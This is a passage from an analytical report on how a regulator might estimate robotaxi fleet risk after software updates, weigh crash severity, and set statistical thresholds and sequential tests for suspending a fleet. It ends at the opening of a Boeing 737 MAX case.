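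The power prior discounts the fleet's old record but leaves the reference class at full weight. The estimate therefore moves towards the class average as soon as the company installs the update. If the fleet has a bad record, its estimated risk falls before the new version has driven a mile.

Evolutionary credibility, the branch of credibility theory that lets true rates change over time, offers an alternative. Actuaries developed such methods because older models give a ten-year-old claim as much weight as last year's, as *A Claim Score for Dynamic Claim Counts Modeling* (2018) points out. *A simple Bayesian state-space model for the collective risk model* (Ahn, Jeong and Lu, 2021) reviews a version by Harvey and Fernandes (1989), which multiplies both parameters of the current gamma curve by a factor q. That curve already includes the reference class, so the model discounts the class as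 well. The mean stays the same, and the variance grows by a factor of 1/q.

In the running example, the curve after the first million miles has a = 10 and b = 3. With q equal to one half, these become 5 and 1.5. The estimate remains 3.33, but the regulator is less sure of it.

| Treatment of the old record | Estimate at the update | Probability that the true rate exceeds 4 | Estimate after 200,000 clean miles | Probability that the true rate exceeds 4 |
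|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in full | 3.33 | 24% | 3.13 | 18% |
| Halve the record, keep the class (power prior) | 2.80 | 13% | 2.59 | 9% |
| Halve both (Harvey–Fernandes) | 3.33 | 29% | 2.94 | 19% |
| Reset | 2.00 | 4% | 1.82 | 2% |

The same factor of one half thus lowers the probability of danger under the power prior and raises it under the Harvey–Fernandes model. The power prior suits a company that has replaced its system with something quite different, because the class average is then the best guide to the new system. For an ordinary update of unknown quality, the Harvey–Fernandes assumption seems more reasonable, because a bad version gives no reason to expect the company's next one to be average.

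However, repeated discounting also reduces the weight given to the class average. After five updates in quick succession, the class and the old record together would count as less than 100,000 miles, and one incident in the next 100,000 miles would double the estimate to 6.8. A regulator can prevent this by letting the estimate move back towards the class average. *An Observation-Driven State-Space Model for Claims Size Modeling* (2024) does something similar for the size of insurance claims, averaging the estimate from past claims with the original mean.

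Insurers usually give older experience less weight. Morris (2026), in *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay*, warns that old experience can be "actively harmful" once the risk has changed, and estimates the rate of decay from the data instead of leaving it to judgement. Among 96 US commercial motor insurers, good forecasts for the mid-sized ones required several years of experience, while those for the largest depended mainly on recent years. A regulator has too few fleets to estimate decay this way. It should discount the record when the software changes rather than as time passes, because a month without changes makes the record older but no less relevant.

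### How large a discount

One half is an arbitrary choice. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the fraction of old data that gives the best predictions on average:

fraction = d / (2ND + d)

Here d is the number of unknown quantities in the model, N is the amount of old data, and D measures how far the old and new distributions differ per observation. An incident rate is a single unknown, so d is 1. For Poisson incidents and a modest change in the rate, the formula becomes approximately

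fraction = C / (C + w), where C = V / δ²

V is the process variance, w is the old exposure, and δ is how much the update changes the true rate. As Reznik notes, the fraction has the form of a Bühlmann credibility weight. With V equal to 2, as in the running example, it gives these results.

| Old record (million miles) | Miles that count if the rate changes by 0.5 | Miles that count if the rate changes by 1 |
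|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | 0.7 million |
| 10 | 4.4 million | 1.7 million |
| 100 | 7.4 million | 2.0 million |

So a fixed percentage discount is wrong for long records. Half of 100 million miles is still 50 million, enough to outweigh anything the new version does. Under Reznik's formula, the old record can never count for more than C. For a record of one million miles, a discount of one half implies that the update changed the rate by about 1.4 incidents per million miles, which is a large change in a class that averages 2. The formula is only a rough guide for a record this short, because it assumes plenty of data and leaves out the reference class.

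Reznik also shows that discounting all the old data predicts better than keeping part of it at full weight, which is an argument against counting only the last six months. The regulator does not need to keep lowering the fraction as the new version accumulates miles, because those miles outweigh the old ones anyway.

Nobody knows δ in advance, and the incidents in the example hardly help to estimate it. Even if the rate had never changed, all six would have fallen in the first million of the 1.2 million miles about a third of the time. But Reznik finds that using twice the best fraction does little harm, so a rough guess at δ is enough.

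Basing the discount on the size of the change also stops companies from gaining by splitting an update into smaller ones. If the changes are independent, the squares of their sizes add, so ten updates that each shift the rate by about 0.3 reduce the old record as much as one that shifts it by 1. If the regulator instead halved the record at every release, ten releases would leave about a thousandth of it.

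### Letting versions share a company's record

A hierarchical model such as Jang's treats a company's versions as separate but related, with effects drawn from a common bell curve. *ANPP* (2024) cites earlier work that links the width of such a curve to the discount in a power prior. The more versions differ, the less we can learn about a new one from an old one. The hierarchical model doesn't account for the order of releases, so it treats the latest version as being as similar to the first as to the one just before it.

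Suppose that half the between-system variance in the running example comes from lasting differences between companies and half from differences between versions. If a company has had n equally long releases over w million miles and an observed rate of 6, the best linear estimate for its next version, before that version has driven, is

2 + 4 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/n + 2/w)

The 4 is the gap between the observed rate and the class average. After one version with 6 incidents in a million miles, the estimate is 2.67, and 200,000 miles without an incident lower it to 2.44. After one version with 60 incidents in ten million miles, the estimate is 3.67. If those 60 incidents occurred across 50 releases, the estimate rises to 4.82, because 50 bad versions are evidence that the problem lies with the company. Under this model, a company with a bad record would therefore raise its estimate by renaming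 releases.

The model requires each version's mileage, which Jang did not have. Jang also allows a version's performance to vary by city, since software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might do worse in San Francisco. For the same reason, even if an update worked well in Phoenix, a regulator should be slow to discount a San Francisco record.

### Evidence about the update itself

Engineers have long used the failure history of older machines to assess new ones, but Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that software makes this harder. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculated how much confidence in the update matters. In their example, a company wants to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.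 The assessors begin 90 percent confident that the old version is a hundred times safer than human drivers. It has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to reach 95 percent confidence in the company's claim for that version.

If the assessors are certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 percent sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

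These figures are high because the method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favourable starting probabilities that fit the assessors' stated beliefs. In the worst case, the old version was almost perfect and the update made it much worse. More incident-free miles from the old version can't rule that out, and beyond a certain point they make it harder to show that the new version is safe. Confidence in an update therefore has to come from evidence about the update. This worst-case approach suits a company that has to prove its system safe better than it suits a regulator that has to prove a system dangerous.

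Recent work has not settled how much of the record survives a software update. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the practice of reusing old evidence either in full or not at all. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessors are 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. But the software stays the same throughout, and they leave updates to future work.

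Until that work exists, a regulator has to judge each update from the engineering evidence. Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of a change. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes an analysis of each update's effect on safety, followed by fresh validation. Its case study is an end-to-end system from the British company Wayve, in which one trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Retraining such a model to correct one behaviour may alter others. A regulator could ask the company to run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and report how often and where their decisions differ.

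Whether the company has found the fault matters even more. Suppose one fault caused four of the six incidents and the update has certainly removed it. The regulator can drop those four incidents but keep all the miles, since other faults could have caused incidents during them. The estimate becomes (4 + 2) / 3.2 = 1.88. If there is a 50% chance that the repair worked, the estimate is about 2.50. Companies will be tempted to blame every old incident on something they have since fixed, so the regulator should make this adjustment only when the company can reproduce the failure in the old version and show that the new one avoids it.

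Regression tests rerun situations that earlier versions handled correctly, to check whether the repair broke something else. Zhao and colleagues list them, along with simulation, as ways to support the belief that a new version is no worse. Regression tests can't reveal a fault in a situation that nobody thought to test. Zhao and colleagues also warn against relying on a history of steady improvement, because some updates make a system less reliable and a forecast based on the trend will miss this until the next failure.

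Road tests before release add little evidence at the distances regulators require. In California, a company that wants to change the operating parameters of its deployment permit must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. A fleet with a true rate of 6 would have an 86 percent chance of finishing those miles without an incident.

If the same failure happens again after an update, as it did after a Waymo recall, the regulator should restore much of the weight it had removed from the old incidents. Suppose the regulator was 80 percent sure that the update had cut the rate of one type of failure from 4 per million miles to 0.4. One recurrence within 200,000 miles would lower that confidence to 45 percent, while 200,000 miles without a recurrence would raise it only to 89 percent.

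### What companies would have to disclose

Even when a company discloses the software version in the federal crash file, the label may be too coarse to separate the crashes before an update from those after it. Nearly all the Waymo crashes that Jang counted are labeled "5th Generation ADS Version 10".

A regulator that wants to discount old records should therefore require an identifier and a date for every release, along with the miles each version drives in each city. Before each release, the company should also state what it has changed and which past incidents it expects the change to prevent, so that it can't choose those incidents later. The California DMV already expects manufacturers to refine their safety cases throughout a system's life, and manufacturers could include this information in those safety cases without making it public. If a company does not provide it, the regulator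 should keep the old incidents at full weight.

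## Allowing for severity and for harms that have not yet happened

An incident count treats a scraped bumper the same as a death. On its safety page, Waymo estimates that 41 percent of the crashes it reports to NHTSA, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. A regulator cares far more about the few crashes that seriously injure someone. But because these are rare, a fleet may drive for years before anyone can estimate their rate from its own record.

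### Frequency and severity

Insurers split risk into frequency (how often claims occur) and severity (the average cost of a claim). Multiplying the two gives the expected cost. Insurers still lack good figures on either for robotaxis. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, says insurers need credible data on frequency, severity, causes and repair costs before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones, as Noah Washington reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (2026).

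A regulator could add up all the harm in a fleet's record, but a few severe incidents would dominate the total. Suppose 199 incidents in every 200 do 1 unit of harm each and the other one does 500. The average is about 3.5 units. If X is the harm from one incident and m is the expected number of incidents, the standard deviation of the total, as a fraction of its mean, is

√(average of X²) / (average of X × √m) = 10.1 / √m

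The relative standard error of a simple count of m incidents is 1/√m. Because incidents vary in severity, 100 incidents measure this fleet's harm per mile only about as precisely as one incident measures its incident rate. If fleets differ in harm per mile by the same proportion as they differ in incident rates, the credibility constant K in the running example rises from 2 million miles to about 205 million.

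Counting severe incidents separately doesn't solve the problem. In the running example, the standard deviation of the true rates is half the class average μ. If the same is true of severe incidents, B is μ²/4 and, since V is μ, K is 4/μ. The rarer the harm, the further a fleet must drive before its own record gets much weight. The table shows results for a hypothetical class with Waymo's average rates.

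| Type of crash | Rate per million miles | K (million miles) | Weight after 10 million miles | Weight after 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 6 | 63% | 94% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 14 | 42% | 88% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 362 | 3% | 22% |

The last rate comes from only three crashes in 271.3 million miles, a count implied by Waymo's published percentages.

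A better approach is to estimate frequency mainly from the fleet's own record and take severity from the reference class. The fleet with six incidents in its first million miles has an estimated rate of 3.33 per million. If one incident in 200 is severe across the class, the regulator should expect about one severe incident every 60 million miles.

This assumes that the fleet's incidents are as bad as its peers', which may be wrong if the fleet drives on faster roads. For *Rise of the machines*, the full study behind the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's comparison of Waymo with human drivers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported to the police 18 percent of the crashes on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, and 44 percent of those on roads with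 limits above 45. A regulator should therefore use separate severity figures for slow and fast roads.

### The rule of three

A fleet with no serious crashes still has some unknown rate of them, and its mileage limits how high that rate could plausibly be. If the true rate is λ per mile, the probability of no events in n miles is e^(−λn). The highest rate that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of a clean record satisfies

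e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in n miles, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

Waymo reports no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of the five areas where it publishes comparisons.

| Area | Million miles | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit for Waymo per million miles |
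|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10.1 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the fleet there has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15 percent chance of the same clean record. Waymo's record elsewhere is good reason to think its Atlanta cars are safer than the limit of 0.35 suggests, but that evidence comes from the reference class. The zero counts may also be slightly too favourable, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and classes a crash as "unknown" when it can't get one.

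### Applying the rule to road deaths

The best-known use of this reasoning for self-driving cars is by two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they were no deadlier than American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death, the confidence gained from n clean miles is

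C = 1 − Rⁿ

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That distance is about 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

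Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its spring pace would have passed 275 million in early July. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. The California State Assembly paper counts two deaths in crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between 2021 and June 2026, presumably the two that journalists have described. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that this was the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit the motorcycle, according to Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*. A third person died in August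 2026, after the mileage figures end, when a car in Dallas hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News's *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

If a regulator excludes the two earlier deaths because the Waymo cars apparently did not cause them, the upper limit is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost equal to the human rate. If the regulator includes them, the limit is 2.3, more than twice the human rate. Waymo would then have to reach a total of 578 million miles with no further deaths to lower the limit to 1.09.

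Neither comparison is quite fair. Excluding deaths that other people caused favours Waymo, because the human rate includes such deaths. Including them overstates Waymo's rate by comparison, because the human rate counts each death once however many vehicles were involved, while Waymo's would count a whole death for each one, even when other vehicles were involved. The human figure also covers motorways and rural roads, where Waymo had driven little or not at all. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test its effect on deaths. At the national human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths on average, and two or fewer 43 percent of the time.

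Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would need 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths to estimate its rate within 20 percent of the true figure. At its pace in the spring of 2026, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far.

The rule of three also assumes that the system and the way people use it never change. The software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed this out in an email quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If a regulator counts only half the miles because of software updates, every upper limit doubles.

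### How workers' compensation treats large losses

American employers buy workers' compensation insurance to cover employees hurt at work. Most states use an experience-rating plan run by the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI), which raises or lowers an employer's premium according to its own losses. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains that chance affects how much an accident costs more than it affects whether the accident happens. The same accident costs the insurer far more if it kills a young parent than if it kills an older worker with no dependants, though the two workplaces may be equally dangerous.

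The plan therefore divides each loss at a split point. The part below it is the primary loss, which mainly reflects frequency, and the rest is the excess loss, which reflects severity. The plan gives the primary loss more weight when it adjusts the premium, and it also caps each loss. The table uses the $25,500 split point that the North Carolina Rate Bureau lists from April 2025 and the $250,000 cap from NCCI's example. For illustration, the last column counts each dollar of excess loss as 25 cents of primary loss, but the actual weights vary with the size of the employer.

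| Employer's losses | Total cost | Primary part | Excess part after the cap | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| One of $50,000 | $50,000 | $25,500 | $24,500 | $31,625 |
| One of $500,000 | $500,000 | $25,500 | $224,500 | $81,625 |

Ten small losses count for more than one loss with the same total cost, because an employer with ten accidents will probably have more accidents in future, and any of them could be expensive. The $500,000 loss costs ten times as much as the ten small ones but counts for only 1.6 times as much.

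The state of Washington, which runs its own plan, raises the primary part gradually as the loss grows instead of stopping it at a fixed point. Under a rule published by the Washington State Legislature, the primary part is $31,911 for a $35,000 loss that includes lost working time and $54,967 for a $150,000 loss. All losses above a cap of $398,730 count equally, so a $2 million loss counts no more than a $500,000 loss.

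A regulator could copy this structure by giving every injury crash one point and adding a few points for a serious or fatal one, up to a cap. Worse crashes would then count for more, but a single unlucky crash would not dominate the record. According to SAIF's *NCCI plan performance improvement strategy*, an Oregon insurer's summary of recent changes, NCCI set its cap at the 95th percentile of claims for lost working time because very large losses generally do not help to predict future losses. The resulting lower caps did not make the plan less accurate.

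However, a regulator can't spread deaths the way an insurer spreads the cost above the cap across all its customers. The cap is suitable for predicting a fleet's future crashes but does not measure how much a death matters. The regulator should still investigate every death and use the uncapped severity of the whole class to estimate future harm.

NCCI kept the plan's split point the same for many years while claims became much more expensive, so a growing share of each claim fell into the excess part, where it had little influence. *The Recent Review and Changes to the National Council on Compensation Insurance's...* (Evans, 2021) identifies the unchanged split point as the main reason the plan's performance got worse. NHTSA's $1,000 threshold for reporting minor crashes could cause a similar problem, because more scrapes will cross it as repairs become more expensive.

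The plan also counts only 30 percent of a claim that involves medical costs but no lost wages. According to NCCI, this gives employers less reason to pay for small injuries themselves and keep them off the record. A robotaxi company would also be tempted to keep minor scrapes off the record if each one brought it closer to suspension.

### When near misses and minor crashes help

A precursor is an event that sometimes leads to serious harm, such as a near miss or a minor crash. If a known share of precursors end in serious harm, a regulator can multiply that share by the precursor rate and get an estimate long before the serious harm occurs. The relative error in the estimate is approximately

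√(1/N + s²)

where N is the number of precursors and s is the relative error in the share. With 400 precursors and a share that could be wrong by 50 percent, the error is 50 percent. With 40,000 precursors it is still 50 percent, which is no better than counting four serious crashes directly. Precursors are therefore valuable only if the regulator knows the share well and it is the same for the fleet under review.

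Safety managers have often assumed a fixed ratio between minor and serious accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. The federal crash reports seem to fit his ratio of minor to major injuries. Of the 218 injury crashes since 2021 in the California State Assembly paper's count, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones, a ratio of about 26 to 1.

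The match is probably a coincidence, because the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones changes with the driver. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have about 18 injury crashes for each crash that causes a serious injury or death, while Waymo has about 61. If Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes had been as severe as human ones, about ten would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 1 percent.

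The likely reason is that Waymo's crashes differ in kind from those of human drivers. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions and 8 percent are collisions between vehicles at intersections. For human drivers, the shares are about 17 and 39 percent. Teoh and colleagues judged 72 percent of side-impact crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with 11 percent of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction.

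A regulator using the human ratio would overestimate Waymo's serious crashes more than threefold. A fixed ratio can also underestimate serious crashes. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 35 percent of Cruise's crashes were possibly serious enough to report, compared with 18 to 19 percent for other companies. This share also varied by city, from 13 percent in Los Angeles to 33 percent in Phoenix. Applying the overall share of 22 percent to Cruise would have understated its more serious crashes by more than a third. Cruise may have had harder crashes or reported fewer trivial ones, and the judgements were subjective. In either case, a fixed ratio would have misled the regulator about Cruise, which later lost its permits.

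There is better evidence for a looser link between minor and serious crashes. Compared with human drivers, Waymo has 82 percent fewer crashes that cause an injury, 82 percent fewer in which an air bag deploys, and 95 percent fewer that cause a serious injury or death. The figures for less serious crashes showed the direction of the difference in serious crashes but understated its size. A regulator can therefore treat a rise in minor crashes as a warning, but it should not use their number to estimate expected deaths unless it has a ratio for the same type of crash, on similar roads, with similar software.

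Precursors are most useful when the regulator understands how they lead to harm. Suppose one of California's immobilization reports shows that a car was stuck on a railway line for ten minutes. If the timetable has one train an hour, the chance of a train arriving in that time is about one in six, and the regulator can calculate this without waiting for a collision. Reports on hard braking must name the type of object the system identified as the reason for braking, which could help investigators separate stops for real pedestrians from stops for nothing. If the regulator penalised all hard braking, a company could improve its score by making its cars brake later.

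An event can also justify action because of the failure it exposes, even if nobody knows how often that failure leads to harm. Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after some had entered a closed construction zone, although Waymo said nobody was hurt.

### Catastrophic harms

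Some harms are so large that a regulator can't wait for one to happen before acting. A faulty update or a cyberattack, for example, could make hundreds of robotaxis dangerous in the same hour. Exposure to such an event should be measured by how long the fleet has operated and how many updates it has received, rather than by miles, because the whole fleet shares the same software and network. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020. After about six years without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one catastrophe every two years. Adding cars would put more people at risk without lowering this limit.

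Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars drives 50 million miles a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of a software failure that kills 50 people. The expected toll is half a death a year, about as many as human drivers would cause over the same distance at the national rate. Yet the fleet would have a 94 percent chance of going six years without the failure, and its record would look excellent until the failure happened.

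For these harms, the regulator has to rely on tests and engineering analysis. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran this test itself, and because the test covers only crashes that humans have already had, it can't reveal new kinds of failure that the software might introduce.

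A safety case has to cover those failures too. Waymo says its safety case lists possible hazards and sets criteria that each release must meet. For a fleet-wide failure, a regulator could ask for evidence that an attacker can't send commands to the cars, that the company can stop them all remotely, and that a car stops safely if it loses its connection. It could also require the company to install each update on 20 cars before the rest. A fault that appears quickly would then affect at most 20 cars, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

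Kalra and Paddock accept that some uncertainty will remain even with better methods, and recommend rules that can change as the technology does. Incidents can still contradict an engineering argument, even though their absence can't prove it. If a company is right to claim in its safety case that a failure will happen no more than once in 100 million miles, the chance of seeing it in the first million is at most 1 percent. If the failure does happen in that first million, the regulator should doubt the safety case, including its claims about failures that have not happened yet.

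## Setting the point at which the estimate justifies suspension

In the running example, a fleet has 6 incidents in its first million miles, and there is a 24 percent chance that its underlying rate exceeds the tolerable 4 per million. Whether that is enough to suspend it depends on how much harm would come from suspending a fleet whose rate is tolerable, compared with leaving one in service whose rate is too high.

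### The rule and the two costs

Let p be the probability that the fleet's true rate is above the tolerable rate. If the regulator suspends, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and each wrongful suspension costs S. If it lets the fleet continue, it is wrong with probability p, and each such mistake costs C. Suspension has the lower expected cost when

p × C > (1 − p) × S

Dividing both sides by S and rearranging gives

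p > 1 / (1 + R), where R = C / S

The threshold therefore depends only on how many times worse it is to leave a dangerous fleet running than to halt an acceptable one.

| R: cost of wrongly continuing divided by cost of wrongly suspending | Suspend when the probability passes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3.1 | 24% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

At an estimate of 24 percent, suspension is right only if wrongly continuing does more than about R = 3.1 times as much harm as wrongly suspending. Officials may find R easier to discuss than a probability, because choosing it requires them to say how many weeks of lost service they would accept to avoid an injury. A regulator that refuses to choose R still relies on an implicit value whenever it decides whether to suspend.

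The formula treats a fleet slightly over the limit as if it were as harmful as one far over it. If the harm from a wrong decision instead grows in proportion to the gap between the true rate and the limit, the required ratio for this fleet rises from 3.1 to about 4.5, because most of the 24 percent probability of exceeding the limit lies just above 4. The shape of the reference class matters more. If the class consists mostly of sound fleets with an occasional very bad one, the same six incidents give a probability of 59 percent, and suspension is right even when wrongly continuing is only 0.7 times as bad as wrongly suspending. A regulator whose R is 2 would suspend under this assumption about the class but not under the original one.

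### Who sets the tolerable rate

The tolerable rate and R are judgements about how much harm the public should accept, and data can't settle them. The analysts who estimate the fleet's rate shouldn't choose either number, since they could then reach any result they liked. A legislature has the best claim to set the numbers, but it would struggle to revise them as the technology changes. A reasonable compromise is for the agency to propose both numbers, consult the public, and publish them before it has a case to decide.

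The regulator could instead hold each company to the incident rate it claimed in its safety case. This would avoid an argument about the right number, and a company could hardly call its own figure unfair. But it would reward companies for claiming a high rate, so the regulator would still need to set a maximum.

Aviation has published numbers of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates the risk from a fault in airliners already in service and compares it with written guidelines. These are the levels for large airliners in a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which would replace the 2011 edition.

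| Measure of risk | Level | What the draft suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths expected over the fleet's remaining life without a mandatory fix | 3 | Treat the fault as a safety issue |
| Chance of death for one person per flight hour | 1 in 10 million | Treat the fault as a safety issue |
| The same chance while a fix is under way | 1 in 1 million | Consider urgent action and minimize passenger flights |
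| The same chance while a fix is under way | 1 in 100,000 | No passenger flights for any period |
| Deaths expected while a fix is under way | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic accident | Finish the fix before the total reaches this level |

The FAA looks at total harm as well as the risk to each person, because a small risk per flight can lead to many deaths across a large fleet. A robotaxi regulator could do the same, but it also needs to consider who bears the risk. Unlike a passenger, a cyclist beside the car has not chosen to take that risk, so a regulator might reasonably set a lower tolerable rate for injuries to people outside the vehicle.

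### When the replacement is more dangerous

Suspending a fleet removes its incidents but adds those of whatever replaces it. Suppose the fleet in the example would have driven another million miles during the suspension, and that human drivers have 5 incidents of the same kind per million miles. If ride-hailing drivers covered those miles instead, the expected number of incidents would rise from 3.33 to 5.

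However, replacement trips may cover fewer miles. Waymo's cars had passengers aboard for 52.5 percent of their miles. If this fleet is similar and its passengers drove themselves, they would cover about 525,000 miles and have 2.6 incidents. Suspension would then prevent about 0.7 incidents. Some people would take a bus or stay at home, which would further reduce the number of incidents on replacement trips.

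The break-even rate, at which suspension neither adds nor prevents harm, is the replacement's expected incidents divided by the miles the fleet would have driven. If the tolerable rate is below the break-even rate, the regulator will sometimes suspend a fleet and cause more injuries. It might still choose to do so because suspension gives other companies a motive to fix faults early, and a fleet that improves during a short suspension may prevent many injuries later. But the regulator should state these reasons openly, because the people hurt in the replacement cars won't appear in any record of the suspension.

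The comparison also has to include severity. Waymo's injury crashes are less often serious than those of human drivers, so a comparison that counts all incidents equally would understate the harm from moving its passengers into human-driven cars.

### Looking more than once

A regulator that watches many fleets will see some alarming records by chance. If ten fleets with the class-average incident rate each drive a million miles a quarter, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of the year's 40 quarterly records has six or more incidents. Checking a single fleet repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a statistician tests accumulating data five times, allowing a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 14 percent.

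The posterior probability provides some protection against overreacting to a short record, because it gives weight to the class average when a system has little data of its own. The table shows the number of incidents at which a fleet's probability reaches 24 percent.

| Million miles | Incidents needed | Observed rate | Chance for a fleet at the class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.0 | 1.7% |
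| 2 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 14 | 4.7 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 17 | 4.3 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 21 | 4.2 | 0.2% |

A fleet at the class average has at most a 3.4 percent chance of reaching the threshold at any of these five checks. Before any driving, a fleet in the class has a 4.2 percent chance of having a true rate above 4. A standard theorem about probabilities updated with new data implies that this chance will reach the 24 percent threshold for at most 4.2/24, or about 18 percent, of fleets, however often the regulator checks. With a 50 percent threshold, the maximum falls to about 8 percent.

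This protection depends on the assumed class. If the regulator overestimates how much fleets differ, each check uses the same mistaken assumption, and frequent checking multiplies the false alarms. A second method that doesn't depend on the class is therefore useful.

### Sequential tests and running scores

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for inspectors who wanted to stop testing as soon as the evidence was clear. The regulator chooses an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, here 2 and 4 per million miles. After k incidents in w million miles, the record is more probable at the unacceptable rate by a factor of

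2ᵏ × e^(−2w)

Each incident doubles this ratio, and each million miles divides it by about 7.4. To keep both error rates near 5 percent, the regulator suspends when the ratio reaches 95/5 = 19 and clears the fleet when it falls to 1/19. Taking logarithms turns this into a count:

suspend if k ≥ 4.2 + 2.9w

clear if k ≤ 2.9w − 4.2

Otherwise, the regulator keeps monitoring the fleet. The fleet with six incidents in a million miles has a ratio of 8.7, so the test would continue. The regulator would need to see eight incidents over that distance to justify suspension.

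Under this test, a fleet with a rate of 4 is suspended after about 3.4 million miles on average, and one with a rate of 2 is cleared after about 4.3 million. A test with a fixed distance and the same error rates needs about 8 million. The delay still harms the public, since the dangerous fleet has about 14 incidents before the regulator acts, twice as many as an acceptable fleet would have had over the same distance.

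Wald's test ends when the regulator clears the fleet, but the fleet keeps driving and the company keeps changing its software. If the regulator left the test running, a long good record would push the ratio so low that a bad update could go unnoticed for millions of miles. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by keeping a running score that can't fall below zero. In this example, every incident adds 1 and every million miles subtracts 2.9. The chart signals an alarm when the score passes a chosen level.

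| Alarm level | Average distance to a false alarm (true rate 2) | Average distance to a correct alarm (true rate 4) | Incidents before a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 million miles | 1.9 million miles | 7 |
| 5 | 58 million miles | 3.5 million miles | 14 |
| 7 | 250 million miles | 5.3 million miles | 21 |

Raising the level from 3 to 5 cuts false alarms to about a fifth as many, but a dangerous fleet then has seven more incidents before the regulator notices it. Across a class that drives 40 million miles a year, a level of 5 would still produce a false alarm about every year and a half.

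A running score would raise too many false alarms to justify suspension on its own, but few enough for a regulator to investigate. The regulator could therefore use the score to decide when to open an investigation, and the posterior probability to decide whether to suspend. The score detects sudden deterioration, and the posterior adds what is known about similar fleets.

### A number without a trigger: the Boeing 737 MAX

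On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, so a software function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed it down.

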